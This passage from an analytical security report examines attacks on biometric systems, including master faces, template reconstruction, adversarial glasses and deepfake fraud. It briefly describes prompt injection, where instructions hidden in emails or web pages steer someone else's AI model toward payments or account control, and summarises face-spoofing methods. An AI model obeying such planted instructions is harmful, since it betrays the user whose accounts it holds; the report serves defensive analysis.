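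I find this argument less convincing than the experiment. If no two people match, the FMR is zero, so the calculation doesn't describe a system that operates at 1 in 10,000. It also assumes that the dense areas the attack depends on don't exist.

Friedlander, Shmelkin and Wolf (2022), in *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks*, repeated the attack on six models, including three recent ones. Nine faces covered between 6% and 60% of the people, and the researchers still considered the attack feasible. Paik and Hwang nevertheless list this paper among the follow-up studies that found no gain over the FMR on modern systems. The two readings are compatible if they concern attackers with different access to the model. Friedlander and colleagues made their faces using the model they were attacking, whereas an outsider usually has to attack an unknown one, as in the experiment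 by Terhörst and colleagues.

### Casting the Net!

Paik and Hwang found a way around this obstacle for an outsider. Many companies pay for a commercial face recognition service, such as Amazon's, instead of building their own, and which service they use is often public. An attacker can open an account with the same service and compare as many photographs of other people as they can afford to. The comparisons reveal how the service arranges faces in its template space, though they give no access to the target company or its customers.

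The second part of the idea is to choose the faces as a set. Earlier researchers had mostly searched among the images a face generator could produce. Paik and Hwang first look for a few points in the template space that together lie close to as many people's templates as possible, and then look for faces that correspond to those points. Finding such faces is not trivial. Shmelkin and colleagues had found nine points that covered 92% of the LFW templates for one model, but when they turned these into images, the best one matched only about 2% of the people.

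The researchers tested the attack on Amazon's service and on three recent open-source systems. They used photographs of about 93,000 people to choose the attacking faces, and the people in two other collections, LFW and CASIA-WebFace, were the victims. For comparison, they measured how often randomly chosen faces succeeded. The table gives the share of people in CASIA-WebFace who could be impersonated at an FMR of 1 in 10,000.

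| Tries | Amazon, random faces | Amazon, master faces | Open-source system, random faces | Open-source system, master faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055% | 0.158% | 0.055% | 0.445% |
| 10 | 0.111% | 0.328% | 0.111% | 0.788% |
| 30 | 0.332% | 1.039% | 0.331% | 2.197% |

The random faces did about as well as the formula predicts. Across both collections, the master faces succeeded 2.03 to 3.13 times as often on Amazon's service and 5.05 to 8.17 times as often on the open-source system in the table. (The highest value for any system at this FMR, in an appendix, is 8.27.)

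For a single account, the danger is still small. Five tries against Amazon's service succeed about as often as five guesses at a PIN with 3,200 possible values, and the open-source system is slightly stronger than a three-digit PIN. But five tries against each of 100,000 accounts would open about 158 accounts on Amazon's service and 445 on the open-source system, compared with 50 in the simple calculation.

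The gain also matters at a door that admits anyone whose face matches one of the enrolled staff. With 1,000 people enrolled and the table's rates for Amazon's service, five random faces would have about a 42% chance of opening it and five master faces about a 79% chance, assuming that matches with different people are independent.

At an FMR of 1 in 100,000, Paik and Hwang report improvements of 1.75 to 9.5 times. I would not put much weight on the upper figure, because it comes from successes against 0.076% of the LFW faces, at most about ten photographs.

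In a side experiment that bears on the earlier dispute, they made master faces using only a recent open-source model and tried them on the other systems. With 30 tries at an FMR of 1 in 10,000, these faces matched between 1.1% and 1.9% of people on the three other open-source systems, against about 0.3% for random faces. On Amazon's commercial service they matched 0.5% to 0.6%, also against about 0.3%, and with only five tries on LFW they did slightly worse than random faces. Terhörst and colleagues had suspected that a master face might work only on the model it was made for. This seems true of the older faces they tested, but as a general rule it seems to underestimate how well master faces work on other models.

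For the attack to work, the target must use a service that the attacker can identify and buy, and the target's customers must resemble the people in the attacker's photographs. The service must also return fairly precise similarity scores. Paik and Hwang suggest that services could add random noise to these scores, and they think the attack gained less on Amazon's service because they made errors in interpreting its scores. Price is a weaker obstacle, since collecting the necessary data from Amazon cost about $100.

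The reported success rates may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the settings that gave the best results, and a real attacker would have to choose them without seeing how the target responds. The researchers compared digital images directly and did not attack any company's working login system. Their tests included no camera and no presentation attack detection (PAD), so the figures measure how well the comparator resists guessing. A real attacker would also have to show the faces to a camera or inject them behind it.

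## Why a biometric cannot be kept secret or replaced

The attackers in these experiments had no picture of their victims, so they had to guess. Someone targeting Anna's account will rarely have to guess, because everyone she meets can see her face and there are probably pictures of her online. She can choose a new PIN if a colleague watches her type it, but she can't replace her face if he photographs it.

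Schneier (1999), in *Biometrics: Uses and Abuses*, concluded that biometrics are not keys. They lack a key's secrecy and randomness, and their owner cannot update or destroy them. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. A credential that works by being secret must be hard for other people to obtain.
2. Its owner must be able to replace it once somebody else has it.
3. It must differ from one service to the next, so that a leak at one does not open the others.
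4. Faces, voices, fingerprints and irises fail these tests, so they cannot work as secrets.

Each biometric fails to a different degree.

| Credential | How others can obtain it | Replacement after exposure | Different for each service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | By watching, tricking the user or robbing a service | A new password | Yes, if the user bothers |
| Cryptographic key | By breaking into the device that holds it | A new key | Yes |
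| Face | From pictures online or taken in public | None, though it changes with age | No |
| Voice | From a recording of a call or a video | None | Only the spoken phrase |
| Fingerprint | From objects the person has touched | Another finger | For up to ten services |
| Iris | From a sharp close-up of the eye | The other eye | For up to two services |

Biometrics have one advantage over passwords because, as Schneier points out, users cannot choose a weak biometric, although some people's biometrics are easier to match than others'.

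### How easily others can obtain it

Schneier imagined a remote system whose users take a Polaroid of themselves and mail it in for comparison with a picture on file. An attacker photographs Alice when she isn't looking and later mails in that picture. Getting a picture of Alice is much easier than making your own face look like hers, and the attack works because the system never checks when or where the picture was taken.

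Faces are the most exposed biometric. Jain and colleagues mention a lawsuit against Clearview AI, a face recognition company, for allegedly collecting about 3 billion face images from social media without permission. Voices are also exposed, since anyone who posts videos or answers calls from strangers may provide samples of their voice.

People also leave fingerprints on things they touch. According to *Tigers Use Scent, Birds Use Calls* (2009), an essay on Schneier's website, hackers had regularly copied officials' prints from objects and posted them on the internet. But a print left on a glass is usually of lower quality than one from a scanner. Jain and colleagues cite tests in which commercial software found the right person for about 70% of prints left on surfaces, searching among 100,000 candidates, and for about 99% of carefully rolled prints, searching among a million. The attacker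 also has to obtain something the target has touched.

The evidence is thinnest for the iris. An article in ACM Queue claims that someone can easily photograph your eye, and Adler, in *Biometric System Security*, lists irises among the traits that available technology can capture without a person's knowledge. Neither source gives a measurement. Jain and colleagues note that iris systems use near-infrared sensors because ordinary cameras have trouble with brown eyes, and that eyelashes and eyelids can make recognition fail. An ordinary photo of a brown-eyed person may therefore be of little use to an attacker, who would need a suitable camera and a clear view.

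### Replacement and reuse

If someone steals the file containing Alice's thumbprint, no authority can issue her a replacement print. Schneier writes that she has only two thumbs, and that a stolen print remains stolen for the rest of her life.

A stolen biometric stays useful for longer if the trait changes little. Jain and colleagues report that the time between two recordings has no significant effect on the accuracy of iris and fingerprint recognition. This means people don't have to enrol again every few years, but also that a stolen print stays useful for decades. Faces change more, and even the best face comparators begin to lose accuracy when the two pictures are 10 to 12 years apart. An old photograph of Anna slowly becomes less useful to an attacker, although newer ones will probably be available.

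When people use the same biometric everywhere, a theft from one system can compromise the others. Schneier's example is a person whose fingerprint starts the car, unlocks medical records and opens the email. Adler worried that somebody might use biometric records from an amusement park ticket to get into bank accounts. His example is realistic, since Jain and colleagues mention that Disney's parks check fingerprints at their entrances, where an average of 427,000 visitors arrive each day. Most people would consider a park's database less important than a bank's, and the park may well spend less on guarding it, even though a visitor may use the same finger at both.

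People can avoid this problem with passwords by choosing a different one for each account, though many don't. Anna could use a different finger for each of ten services, but she would have to use the same face for all of them. Services that share their data can also track her by her face, which links her accounts even if she registered under different names.

### What a database breach adds

*Tigers Use Scent, Birds Use Calls* still described the hacking of a large biometric database as a possibility. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) disclosed that hackers had stolen background investigation records, including Social Security numbers and other sensitive information on 21.5 million people. That September, OPM (2015) raised its estimate of how many of these people had had their fingerprints stolen from about 1.1 million to about 5.6 million, after officials found archived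 records they had not yet analysed. Federal experts believed the ability to misuse the prints was limited at the time, but OPM warned that this could change as technology evolved. It set up a working group with the FBI and other agencies to study possible misuse.

In 2019, photographs of faces leaked from a test at a Texas border crossing, where US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) was trying out face recognition on people in moving cars. The Department of Homeland Security inspector general's *Review of CBP’s Major Cybersecurity Incident during a 2019 Biometric Pilot* (2020) reports that a subcontractor that maintained the cameras copied the pictures to an unencrypted hard drive without permission. The subcontractor later stored them on its own server, which criminals attacked with ransomware. The breach compromised about 184,000 images, or about 100,000 without duplicates, and CBP found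 19 of them on the dark web.

New York's public hospital system, NYC Health + Hospitals, reported in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that an intruder had copied files from its network between November 2025 and February 2026. The files may include fingerprints and palm prints. According to Biometric Update's *Data breach exposes medical, financial, biometric data of 1.8 million* (2026), the breach affected at least 1.8 million people, but it is unclear how many had biometric data copied, or whether they were employees or patients. The hospitals advised people to change any passwords that might have leaked and to consider freezing their credit files, but suggested no equivalent step for fingerprints.

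Adler noticed a tension between two complaints about such losses, that biometrics are not secret and that a stolen biometric cannot be revoked. The second implies that there was a secret to lose. If strangers can already photograph the drivers in Texas, it isn't obvious what they lost in the breach.

The two objections are compatible if secrecy comes in degrees. A breach gives an attacker good recordings of many people at once, often along with their names and other personal details. To get the same fingerprints without a breach, the OPM hackers would have had to collect objects that 5.6 million people had touched. By this reasoning, a breach adds the most damage for irises and fingerprints, which are harder to collect one by one, and the least for faces that are already online.

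### From a stolen template back to a face

Many systems delete the pictures and keep only the templates. *LBFTI* (Shen, Gan and Xia, 2026) quotes a Chinese regulation that forbids organisations from storing raw face images without separate consent or a legal requirement. Adler reports that vendors have long claimed that nobody can turn a template back into a picture, because it contains only a few hundred bytes in a proprietary format and covers only a small part of the image.

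Researchers have since disproved this claim for the three most common biometrics. Jain and colleagues cite studies that reconstructed faces, fingerprints and irises from their templates with high fidelity. In *LBFTI*, a hypothetical attacker has stolen a face template and can submit pictures to the feature extractor that produced it, but doesn't know how the extractor works. The attacker submits photographs of many other people, collects the resulting templates, and trains a neural network on these pairs to generate a picture from a template. The network then produces a face from the stolen template.

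During training, one of the quantities that the network has to minimise is the difference between the original template *t* and the template *t̂* of the reconstructed picture. For templates of *d* numbers, this is:

- Template loss = (1/*d*) × the sum of (*tᵢ* − *t̂ᵢ*)² over all *d* numbers

A low loss means the extractor produces nearly the same numbers for both pictures, so the comparator will tend to accept the reconstruction. The reconstruction can still look quite different from the victim to a human, which was a weakness of earlier methods if an employee also inspected the picture. *LBFTI* therefore generates the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth and skin separately before combining them into a face. In a survey, 85% of participants found that its reconstructions looked more like the original faces than earlier methods' reconstructions did.

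An attacker may not know which extractor produced the stolen template. In *GMoE-FTI*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to reconstruct faces from five kinds of template. They also trained a classifier that estimates which kind a given template most resembles and weights the five outputs accordingly. They tested the combination on seven types of template not used in training, and report that systems accepted the reconstructed faces 40% more often on average than those produced by earlier methods.

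Attackers may not need to steal a template. Adler describes a method called hill climbing, in which the attacker submits a picture, makes small changes to it and keeps those that raise the similarity score the system reports. Encrypting the stored template doesn't help, because the attacker never accesses it. Other researchers suggested rounding the scores to hide small improvements, but Adler found a way around this. He concluded that a system should either restrict which images people can submit or reveal only whether an image matches.

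*Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026) tests reconstructed faces against systems that keep templates encrypted during comparison. When these systems released similarity scores, they accepted more than 98% of the reconstructed faces. In the hardest setting, where the faces had to pass a system with a different feature extractor, the acceptance rate was between 24.6% and 80%. The study also reconstructs templates from yes-or-no answers alone, so hiding the scores, as Adler recommended, may no longer be enough.

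### Template protection

Template protection tries to make a stolen record useless. ISO/IEC 24745, the international standard on protecting biometric information, asks for three properties, which correspond roughly to the three requirements for a secret credential:

- **Irreversibility:** nobody can work out the biometric from the stored record.
- **Renewability:** a service can cancel a leaked record and make a new one from the same biometric.
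- **Unlinkability:** nobody can tell whether records at two services belong to the same person.

Ordinary encryption alone doesn't protect a biometric template from theft, because a conventional system has to decrypt the template for each comparison, and an intruder can take it then. The service also can't store only a hash, as it does with a password, because samples from the same person vary and their hashes wouldn't match.

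Adler describes an iris scheme by Hao and colleagues that gets around this by attaching the biometric to a random key. It uses an operation called XOR, which compares two strings of bits and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. Here is an invented miniature version:

1. At enrolment, the system picks a random key, 1 0, and repeats each bit five times, which gives 11111 00000. The repetition will allow it to correct errors later.
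2. It reads Anna's iris as 10110 01101 and XORs the two strings. It stores the result, 01001 01101, together with a hash of the key, and deletes the key and the iris reading.
3. When Anna returns, her iris reads slightly differently, as 10010 01001. XORing this with the stored string gives 11011 00100.
4. The system takes the majority in each group of five and gets 1 0. The hash of this key matches the stored one, so Anna gets in.

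A stranger with the iris reading 01101 11010 would produce 00100 10111, which gives the key 0 1, and the hash would not match. The real scheme used 2,048-bit iris readings and a 140-bit key. It also used two stronger methods of error correction, one for scattered errors and one for the bursts of errors caused by eyelashes and reflections. It wrongly rejected 0.47% of genuine attempts.

If thieves copy Anna's record, the service can pick a new key and use it to make a new record from the same eye, after which the old key no longer works. This makes the stored record replaceable, much like a password.

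This protection has gaps. Anyone who learns the key can repeat its bits, XOR them with the stolen string and recover Anna's iris reading. A thief who has the record can also try other people's biometrics on it offline, where no system locks them out after five failures. Adler notes that attackers can therefore defeat such schemes simply by exploiting the false match rate (FMR). For a face scheme with an FMR of 1 in 10,000, a collection of 30,000 other faces would have about a 95% chance of including one that releases the key, if the matches are independent. Adler also cites an analysis of a fingerprint scheme whose false match and false non-match rates were equal at about 6.3%, so about one stranger in 16 would get through.

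Unlinkability is not automatic either. Suppose two services have each stored a record of Anna's eye under different keys. If they XOR the records, her two nearly identical iris readings almost cancel out, leaving something close to a validly encoded key. Records of two different eyes would leave something much more random. Designers can prevent this comparison by scrambling the iris reading differently for each service before attaching the key.

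An older approach, revocable biometrics, distorts the sample in a way that the service can change after a leak. One version for fingerprints increased false rejections by 5%. Adler points out that anyone with the distortion key could easily undo the distortion. Since such keys would probably be no safer than today's passwords, he sees no security advantage in many applications over encrypting the template.

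Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data, so the template stays encrypted even during the comparison, but the comparison takes much longer. Jain and colleagues cite a search of 100 million encrypted fingerprints that took 500 seconds, compared with 10 seconds without encryption. The reconstructions that succeeded more than 98% of the time targeted systems of this kind.

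Even a perfect template protection scheme would protect only the stored record. If a photograph of Anna's eye also reads as 10010 01001, it releases the key just as her eye does, and it will release the new key after the service renews the record. Template protection would not have helped the travellers whose pictures leaked in Texas, because the subcontractor had taken the pictures themselves rather than templates.

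### Whether a biometric has to be secret

Denning (2001) argued in *Why I Love Biometrics* that a good biometric system should not depend on secrecy. People recognise a friend by a face that everyone can see, and a photograph does not fool them because they can tell a living person from a picture. Denning wanted computers to make the same distinction by checking for what she called liveness.

If they can do this reliably, the other two requirements also matter much less. Anna doesn't need to replace her face after a leak if a copy of it doesn't unlock anything, and she can safely use it at every service. In its slides, CITeR quotes Denning's slogan that liveness counts, not secrecy, and adds that a stolen biometric is therefore not useful.

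Schneier accepted that biometrics work well if the verifier can establish that the sample matches the one on file and came from the person at the time of verification. He recommended them where the link between the reader and the verifier is secure, for instance to unlock a key stored on a card. Denning agreed with him about the condition but was more confident that ordinary products could meet it.

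Because a biometric cannot be kept secret, the sensor must be able to recognise copies. *On Understanding Biometrics* (2011) defends biometrics against the objection that they are not secret, but adds that they work only to the extent that they are hard to counterfeit. Denning's example of a liveness check was an iris product that looked for the small, constant movements of a living eye. In a 2002 mailing-list reply, *I-P*, Fairbrother objected that a thin contact lens with a fake iris would move too. He offered no test of this, but the objection applies more widely, since an attacker may try to imitate any sign of life that a sensor can measure.

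The system must also reject replayed data, a problem that a friend in the same room as Anna doesn't have. Denning therefore required either that the reader be tightly coupled to the comparator or that an encrypted connection between them prevent replays. She acknowledged that encryption needs its own secret keys, but thought them safer than passwords because no human has to know them. Denning's solution moves the secret from Anna's memory to her device. Unlike Anna's face, a key in her phone can be random, different for each service and easy to replace.

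If somebody finds a way to make copies that pass the liveness check, it will matter again that a biometric cannot be replaced. The operators can improve their sensors or stop relying on the biometric, but the people enrolled cannot change their bodies. The 5.6 million people whose fingerprints the OPM hackers took therefore depend on fingerprint readers to reject copies for as long as they use fingerprints to authenticate.

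## Why attackers choose biometric systems over other AI models

Someone with a good photo of another person may be able to use it to unlock that person's phone or bank account. Attackers also fool other AI models, as when spammers get advertisements past mail filters or pirates get boxing matches past copyright filters. Five questions help compare these targets: what one success is worth, what else the input must do besides fool the model, whether a person is watching, whether the attacker can see the result and retry, and how easily the attacker can get the material needed for the attack.

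### What the input must still achieve

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that most work on defences against adversarial examples had little to do with real security problems. In the usual experiment, the attacker receives a random picture and may alter it only slightly. Real attackers seldom face that restriction, so Gilmer and colleagues sorted attacks by what the attacker is free to submit.

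| Constraint on the attacker | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with changes that no human can notice | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input with any changes that keep its content | A pirated boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a human | A disguise worn past security guards |
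| Content-constrained input | Anything with a certain content or function | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | A stolen phone that unlocks by face |

A pirate can crop a boxing match or film it off a television, because viewers will put up with a worse picture as long as they can follow the fight. A spammer can write a message from scratch as long as it advertises the product, and malware must still run after it gets past the detector.

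A thief who uses a picture of Anna to unlock the stolen phone has what they wanted once it unlocks. They can distort the picture as much as they like if the phone still accepts it, whereas a spammer who garbles a message too much loses customers.

The phone does restrict the thief in two other ways. First, the thief must be accepted as Anna, whereas a spammer needs only a label other than "spam". Gilmer and colleagues call an attack targeted if it needs one specific error. A copy of Anna's face largely meets this requirement because it already resembles her. Second, the thief has to present the copy to a camera. The iPhone X, which Gilmer and colleagues use as their example, measured the depth of a face as well as its brightness, so a flat photograph would lack the depth of a real face. They cite a press report about hackers who said they had fooled the phone anyway.

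### Comparing the targets

The next table applies all five questions to typical targets. Gilmer and colleagues discuss six of them, and this report adds language-model assistants and remote bank login.

| Target | Value of one success | What the input must still do | Person watching | Feedback and retries | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Very little | Advertise something | The recipient, afterwards | Plenty, with the spammer's own mailbox | A new text |
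| Malware detector | From little to a company's data | Run and do its damage | Rarely | Plenty, with a purchased detector | Working malware |
| Copyright matching | The audience of one stream | Stay watchable | Viewers, who side with the pirate | Some, until the site closes the account | A recording |
| Watch-list camera | Entry or escape for one person | Look natural, if guards are present | Often | Few, and failure may mean arrest | A disguise |
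| Road-sign recognition | Disruption, seldom money | Nothing | Drivers and passers-by | Hard to observe | Stickers or paint |
| Language-model assistant | From a forbidden answer to control of an account | Convey a request or command | Sometimes the user | Plenty, with the attacker's own account | A new text |
| Phone unlocking | The phone's contents | Nothing | Usually nobody | A few tries | The phone and a copy |
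| Remote bank login | The money in the account | Nothing | Usually nobody | A few tries on each of many accounts | A copy, and often other credentials |

Fooling a bank's biometric login once may bring in thousands of dollars, while a single spam message earns so little that spammers have to send enormous numbers of them. Biometric systems probably still attract fewer attacks than spam and malware filters, which spammers and malware authors have been attacking on a huge scale for decades.

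A piece of malware can be worth that much too. But according to Gilmer and colleagues, organisations often use statistical malware detectors on the assumption that a motivated attacker can fool them, and in places where attackers have little reason to try. Such a detector's only job may be to send malicious programs to the right human experts. A bank that lets customers in by face alone relies much more heavily on the comparator.

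Road-sign recognition does not restrict the input either, but it is a poor target. Researchers have altered stop signs so that software misreads them, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that anyone who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over or put a bag on it. This requires no knowledge of machine learning and defeats every model. Car designers have to plan for missing signs anyway, since the wind blows some down.

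They also argue that an attacker might alter a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount than the one written on it, but the bank will reverse the payment when a teller compares the two. How much a successful attack is worth therefore depends on whether the attacker can keep the money. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN, 2024) lists signs of suspicious accounts, including deposits that are immediately withdrawn in ways that are hard to reverse, such as transfers to foreign cryptocurrency exchanges.

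Unlimited retries can make up for a lack of skill. Gilmer and colleagues collected pictures that ordinary people had used to fool Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. The pictures included a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. These people presumably knew nothing about the model, but they could keep trying different objects. A phone or bank that locks after five failures removes this advantage, although an attacker can regain some of it by practising on the same commercial comparator or spreading the tries over many accounts.

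Language-model assistants are harder to rank as targets. Some users try to get answers that the developer has forbidden, which may gain them little. An outsider may hide instructions in an email or web page that someone else's assistant will read. There isn't much to steal if the assistant can only write summaries. But if it can read its owner's mail and make payments, a successful attack may be worth as much as access to the owner's bank account. The attacker can also practice on their own assistant first.

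Gilmer and colleagues considered an early version of this attack, in which a television advertisement makes a home voice assistant buy something or switch off a security system. They pointed out that the attack would go unnoticed only if the assistant did not confirm the command aloud or nobody was home to hear it. The same is true of newer assistants. Their appeal to attackers depends heavily on what they can do without asking, and one with broad permissions is a target comparable to a bank login.

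### What one success costs

The table does not show whether an attack is worth the effort. A simple way to estimate this is:

- Cost per success = cost of one attempt ÷ chance that the attempt succeeds

An attack is profitable if each success costs less than the attacker can keep. In a hypothetical example, finding a customer's picture and trying it on the bank's login costs $20 in labor and succeeds 2% of the time, so each success costs an average of $1,000. If the average account yields $3,000, the attacker makes $2,000 per success, even though 98% of attempts fail.

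A 2% success rate is much less useful to an attacker at a staffed border gate than at home. At the gate, the attacker would fail 49 times for each success, every time in front of an officer who can make an arrest. At home, the attacker may lose nothing but time on the same 49 failures. This difference probably matters more than the comparator's accuracy, because a bank and a border agency could buy the same comparator.

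Cheaper copies also make poorer people worth attacking. FinCEN reports that criminals use generative AI, which produces artificial text, pictures, sound and video, to reduce the cost, time and resources they need to get around banks' identity checks. If the attempt in the example cost $4 instead of $20, each success would cost $200, and an account holding $500 would become worth attacking.

### What a guard changes

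A printed photograph may fool an unattended phone, but it is useless if a guard can see the person holding it up. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, looked for attacks that would not attract attention. They knew that masks and pictures from social networks could fool face recognition, but considered these conspicuous and thought liveness checks could largely stop them. Their alternative was glasses with a coloured pattern printed on the frame.

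A computer program adjusted the pattern's colours to make a face recognition model classify many photographs of the wearer as the intended target. It also penalised abrupt changes of colour, which a camera might not capture, and colours that the printer could not reproduce. A printed frame cost about $0.22.

The researchers had full knowledge of the models, which they had partly trained themselves. One recognised 10 people and the other 143, including the three researchers who wore the glasses. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows. When they were only trying to avoid being recognised as themselves, the glasses worked in at least 80% of the pictures. The table shows how often they passed as someone else, first when the model picked the most likely person and then when its confidence also had to pass a threshold.

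| Wearer | Target | People the model knew | Classified as the target | Also above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 41 | Milla Jovovich | 10 | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| Woman, 24 | A male colleague, 24 | 10 | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| Man, 24 | Clive Owen | 10 | 16.13% | 0% |
| Man, 41 | John Malkovich | 143 | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 24 | Colin Powell | 143 | 16.22% | 0% |
| Man, 24 | Carson Daly | 143 | 100% | 100% |

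Sharif and colleagues suggested that success in one picture out of six might be enough against a system that allows unlimited attempts. This is doubtful, because the last column shows that neither of the two weak impersonations ever passed the threshold. The good results may also be weak evidence about Anna's phone, because these models had to choose among a fixed list of people, whereas the phone compares a face with a single template and can reject everyone.

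The researchers also attacked Face++, a commercial service whose internals they did not know, using digital pictures of people with glasses drawn on. All four impersonations succeeded, after an average of between 25 and 134 queries. The service's limit of 50,000 free queries a month was too high to prevent this, but a login that locks after five failures would have prevented it.

It is less clear whether the glasses would fool a guard. Sharif and colleagues did not show them to any observers, and acknowledged that only a study with people could measure how suspicious they looked. *Invisible Mask* (2018) called them conspicuous enough to arouse suspicion. Gilmer and colleagues raised the more basic problem that a guard might compare the person at the gate with a picture of the person the system identified. The 41-year-old man who passed as Milla Jovovich would almost certainly fail that comparison.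 Gilmer and colleagues therefore thought that an impostor would prefer a good prosthetic disguise, which deceives both the guard and the software.

Avoiding recognition is easier. In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021), researchers chose natural-looking make-up to stop a surveillance system from recognising the wearers, without knowing how the system worked. The system recognised them in 47.57% of the frames without make-up, 33.73% with randomly chosen make-up and 1.22% with the make-up the researchers chose. This strong result applies only to concealment.

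Research on wearable attacks has continued. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019), Sharif and colleagues claimed to have made more robust and less conspicuous glasses. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey, describes later attempts with patterned face masks and with medical bandages, which people have an innocent reason to wear. According to *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026), glasses designed with generative networks passed as the target in an average of 67.58% of video frames. The paper also reports that current face recognition is highly vulnerable to faces printed on T-shirts, which may not look odd to a guard.

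Kilany and Mahfouz (2025), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, rate adversarial examples as the most dangerous kind of attack on face verification. They cite the rapid growth in published papers as a sign of how attractive these attacks are, though that growth mainly shows interest among researchers. They also doubt that real attackers often have full knowledge of a model, because its designers usually keep the parameters private. An attacker who is alone with a phone or webcam also doesn't need adversarial glasses that look inconspicuous if an ordinary copy of the victim's face works.

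### Three kinds of fraud

Criminals use deepfakes, which are realistic artificial pictures, videos or recordings, to deceive people on calls, open accounts under false identities, and enter other people's accounts. Only entering another person's account is spoofing of biometric authentication, but news reports often treat all three crimes as evidence that criminals are defeating biometrics.

A CNN report cited by FinCEN describes how a finance worker in Hong Kong paid out $25 million in 2024 after a video call with a deepfake of a chief financial officer. The deepfake fooled the worker without having to pass a biometric face check.

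Fideuram, the private bank of the Italian group Intesa Sanpaolo, lost money in a similar way in 2026. According to Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026), the bank's chairman believed a fraudulent request and told his finance department to arrange transfers abroad. Gulf News' *Fake executives, cloned voice*, which relays the Reuters story, cites two unnamed sources as saying that the chairman first received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the group's chief executive. Someone then called him, using an AI copy of a well-known lawyer's voice, and confirmed the request.

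The bank sent about €95 million to accounts mainly in China and Hong Kong. Authorities helped recover roughly €53 million, but about €36 million remained missing after passing through a network of accounts and into cryptocurrencies. Prosecutors in Milan were investigating one person on suspicion of computer fraud.

Both cases show that a copied face or voice can be worth millions, but neither shows that it would pass a biometric check, because people and comparators make different mistakes. FinCEN cites the Department of Homeland Security's view that a deepfake doesn't have to be very advanced or believable to be effective, because people naturally tend to believe what they see. A comparator has no such tendency, though it may accept a picture that a colleague would find odd. In the Fideuram case, the employees who made the transfers were who they claimed to be, so they could have passed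 biometric checks themselves.

Official evidence is better for accounts opened under false identities. In a November 2024 alert (FIN-2024-Alert004), FinCEN reported that banks had been sending it more reports of suspected deepfakes since 2023. Criminals had altered or generated pictures for driving licences and passports, sometimes combining them with stolen personal data. Some had opened accounts, which they then used to receive and launder money from other frauds.

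The alert is based on press reports, information from the police, and the reports that banks must file when they suspect a crime. Banks may have reported more deepfakes partly because they had begun to look for them, and some of their suspicions may be wrong. They also cannot report deepfakes they never noticed, and FinCEN writes that they often discovered the false documents only when they reviewed a customer's papers a second time. The alert shows that this fraud happens, but it gives no number of cases, so we cannot tell from it how common the fraud is.

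Even among these cases, only some involve a false biometric. A criminal can enrol under a false identity by putting their own portrait on a forged licence and taking a genuine selfie, which passes both the comparison and the liveness check. Other cases do involve spoofing. FinCEN warns of customers who use additional webcam software during a live check, because the software can replace the camera picture with a prepared video.

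Opening a new account is also easier for the attacker than getting into Anna's, because the attacker can choose both the portrait on the document and the face in the selfie, which only have to match each other. To get into Anna's account, the attacker has to match a template that she enrolled herself. But a new account is empty, so it is valuable only for what the attacker can do with it, such as moving stolen money.

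FinCEN says that criminals are trying to get around both identity verification and authentication, but its alert describes no case in which someone used a false face or voice to enter an existing customer's account. The only frauds it describes in any detail are account openings and scams that target people. The incentive to spoof a bank login is therefore easier to demonstrate than actual thefts by this method.

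### Cheaper ways into the same account

A thief who wants someone's money does not care whether they get it by deceiving an AI model. Gilmer and colleagues argue more generally that if an attacker can reach their goal more easily without causing a classification error, studying such errors may miss what matters for that system's security.

Phishing, which tricks people into revealing passwords or codes, is an obvious alternative to spoofing. Suppose that in the earlier example a phishing message costs $1 per customer, including follow-up work, and succeeds 1% of the time. Each success then costs $100 on average, compared with $1,000 for spoofing. Both attacks are profitable, but a sensible criminal would choose phishing even though it succeeds half as often. These figures are invented, and FinCEN offers none that would allow a real comparison.

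Some frauds don't require an attack on the login. In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks a customer into making the payment. Even a perfect biometric system would let the customer log in and send the money, because checking their identity doesn't reveal that someone has lied to them.

Attackers can also bypass the login through account recovery. If a bank lets customers who have lost their phones regain access by answering a few questions by telephone, an attacker can pretend to be Anna and report her phone lost, and the strength of the face check hardly matters. If the bank instead asks for a new selfie and an identity document, it repeats identity proofing, and forged documents that would open a new account might also give access to an existing one.

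The objection holds as long as these routes stay open. But banks try to close them, and as they succeed, the biometric check becomes a more attractive target. FinCEN recommends multifactor authentication, which requires at least two kinds of proof, especially forms that resist phishing. It also recommends live audio or video checks. If a stolen password no longer works without Anna's face, the success rate of phishing alone drops to zero, and an attacker who already has the password may decide that spoofing is worth the $20.

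Criminals' behavior during these checks suggests that they still find the checks an obstacle. FinCEN describes customers who claim repeated technical problems or ask to switch to another means of communication when the bank wants to see them live, and others who refuse multifactor authentication. These customers are apparently looking for an easier way in than deceiving the live check, which fits the objection.

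A different objection applies to phone unlocking, because the thief first has to get the phone. Someone on another continent can't use a picture of Anna from the internet if only the phone in her pocket will accept it. Stealing phones one at a time is slow and risky, and many thieves may only want to sell the device. In Gilmer and colleagues' stolen smartphone scenario, the attacker can present any input, but the scenario starts after the phone has been stolen.

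For some attackers, that first step takes little effort. A jealous partner or a colleague may have the phone and a good opportunity to copy Anna's face. They may want her messages more than her money, and they don't need an attack that works on thousands of people. But a thief who has watched her type her PIN has an easier way in, since phones usually accept the PIN instead of the biometric.

### Which biometric systems are especially attractive

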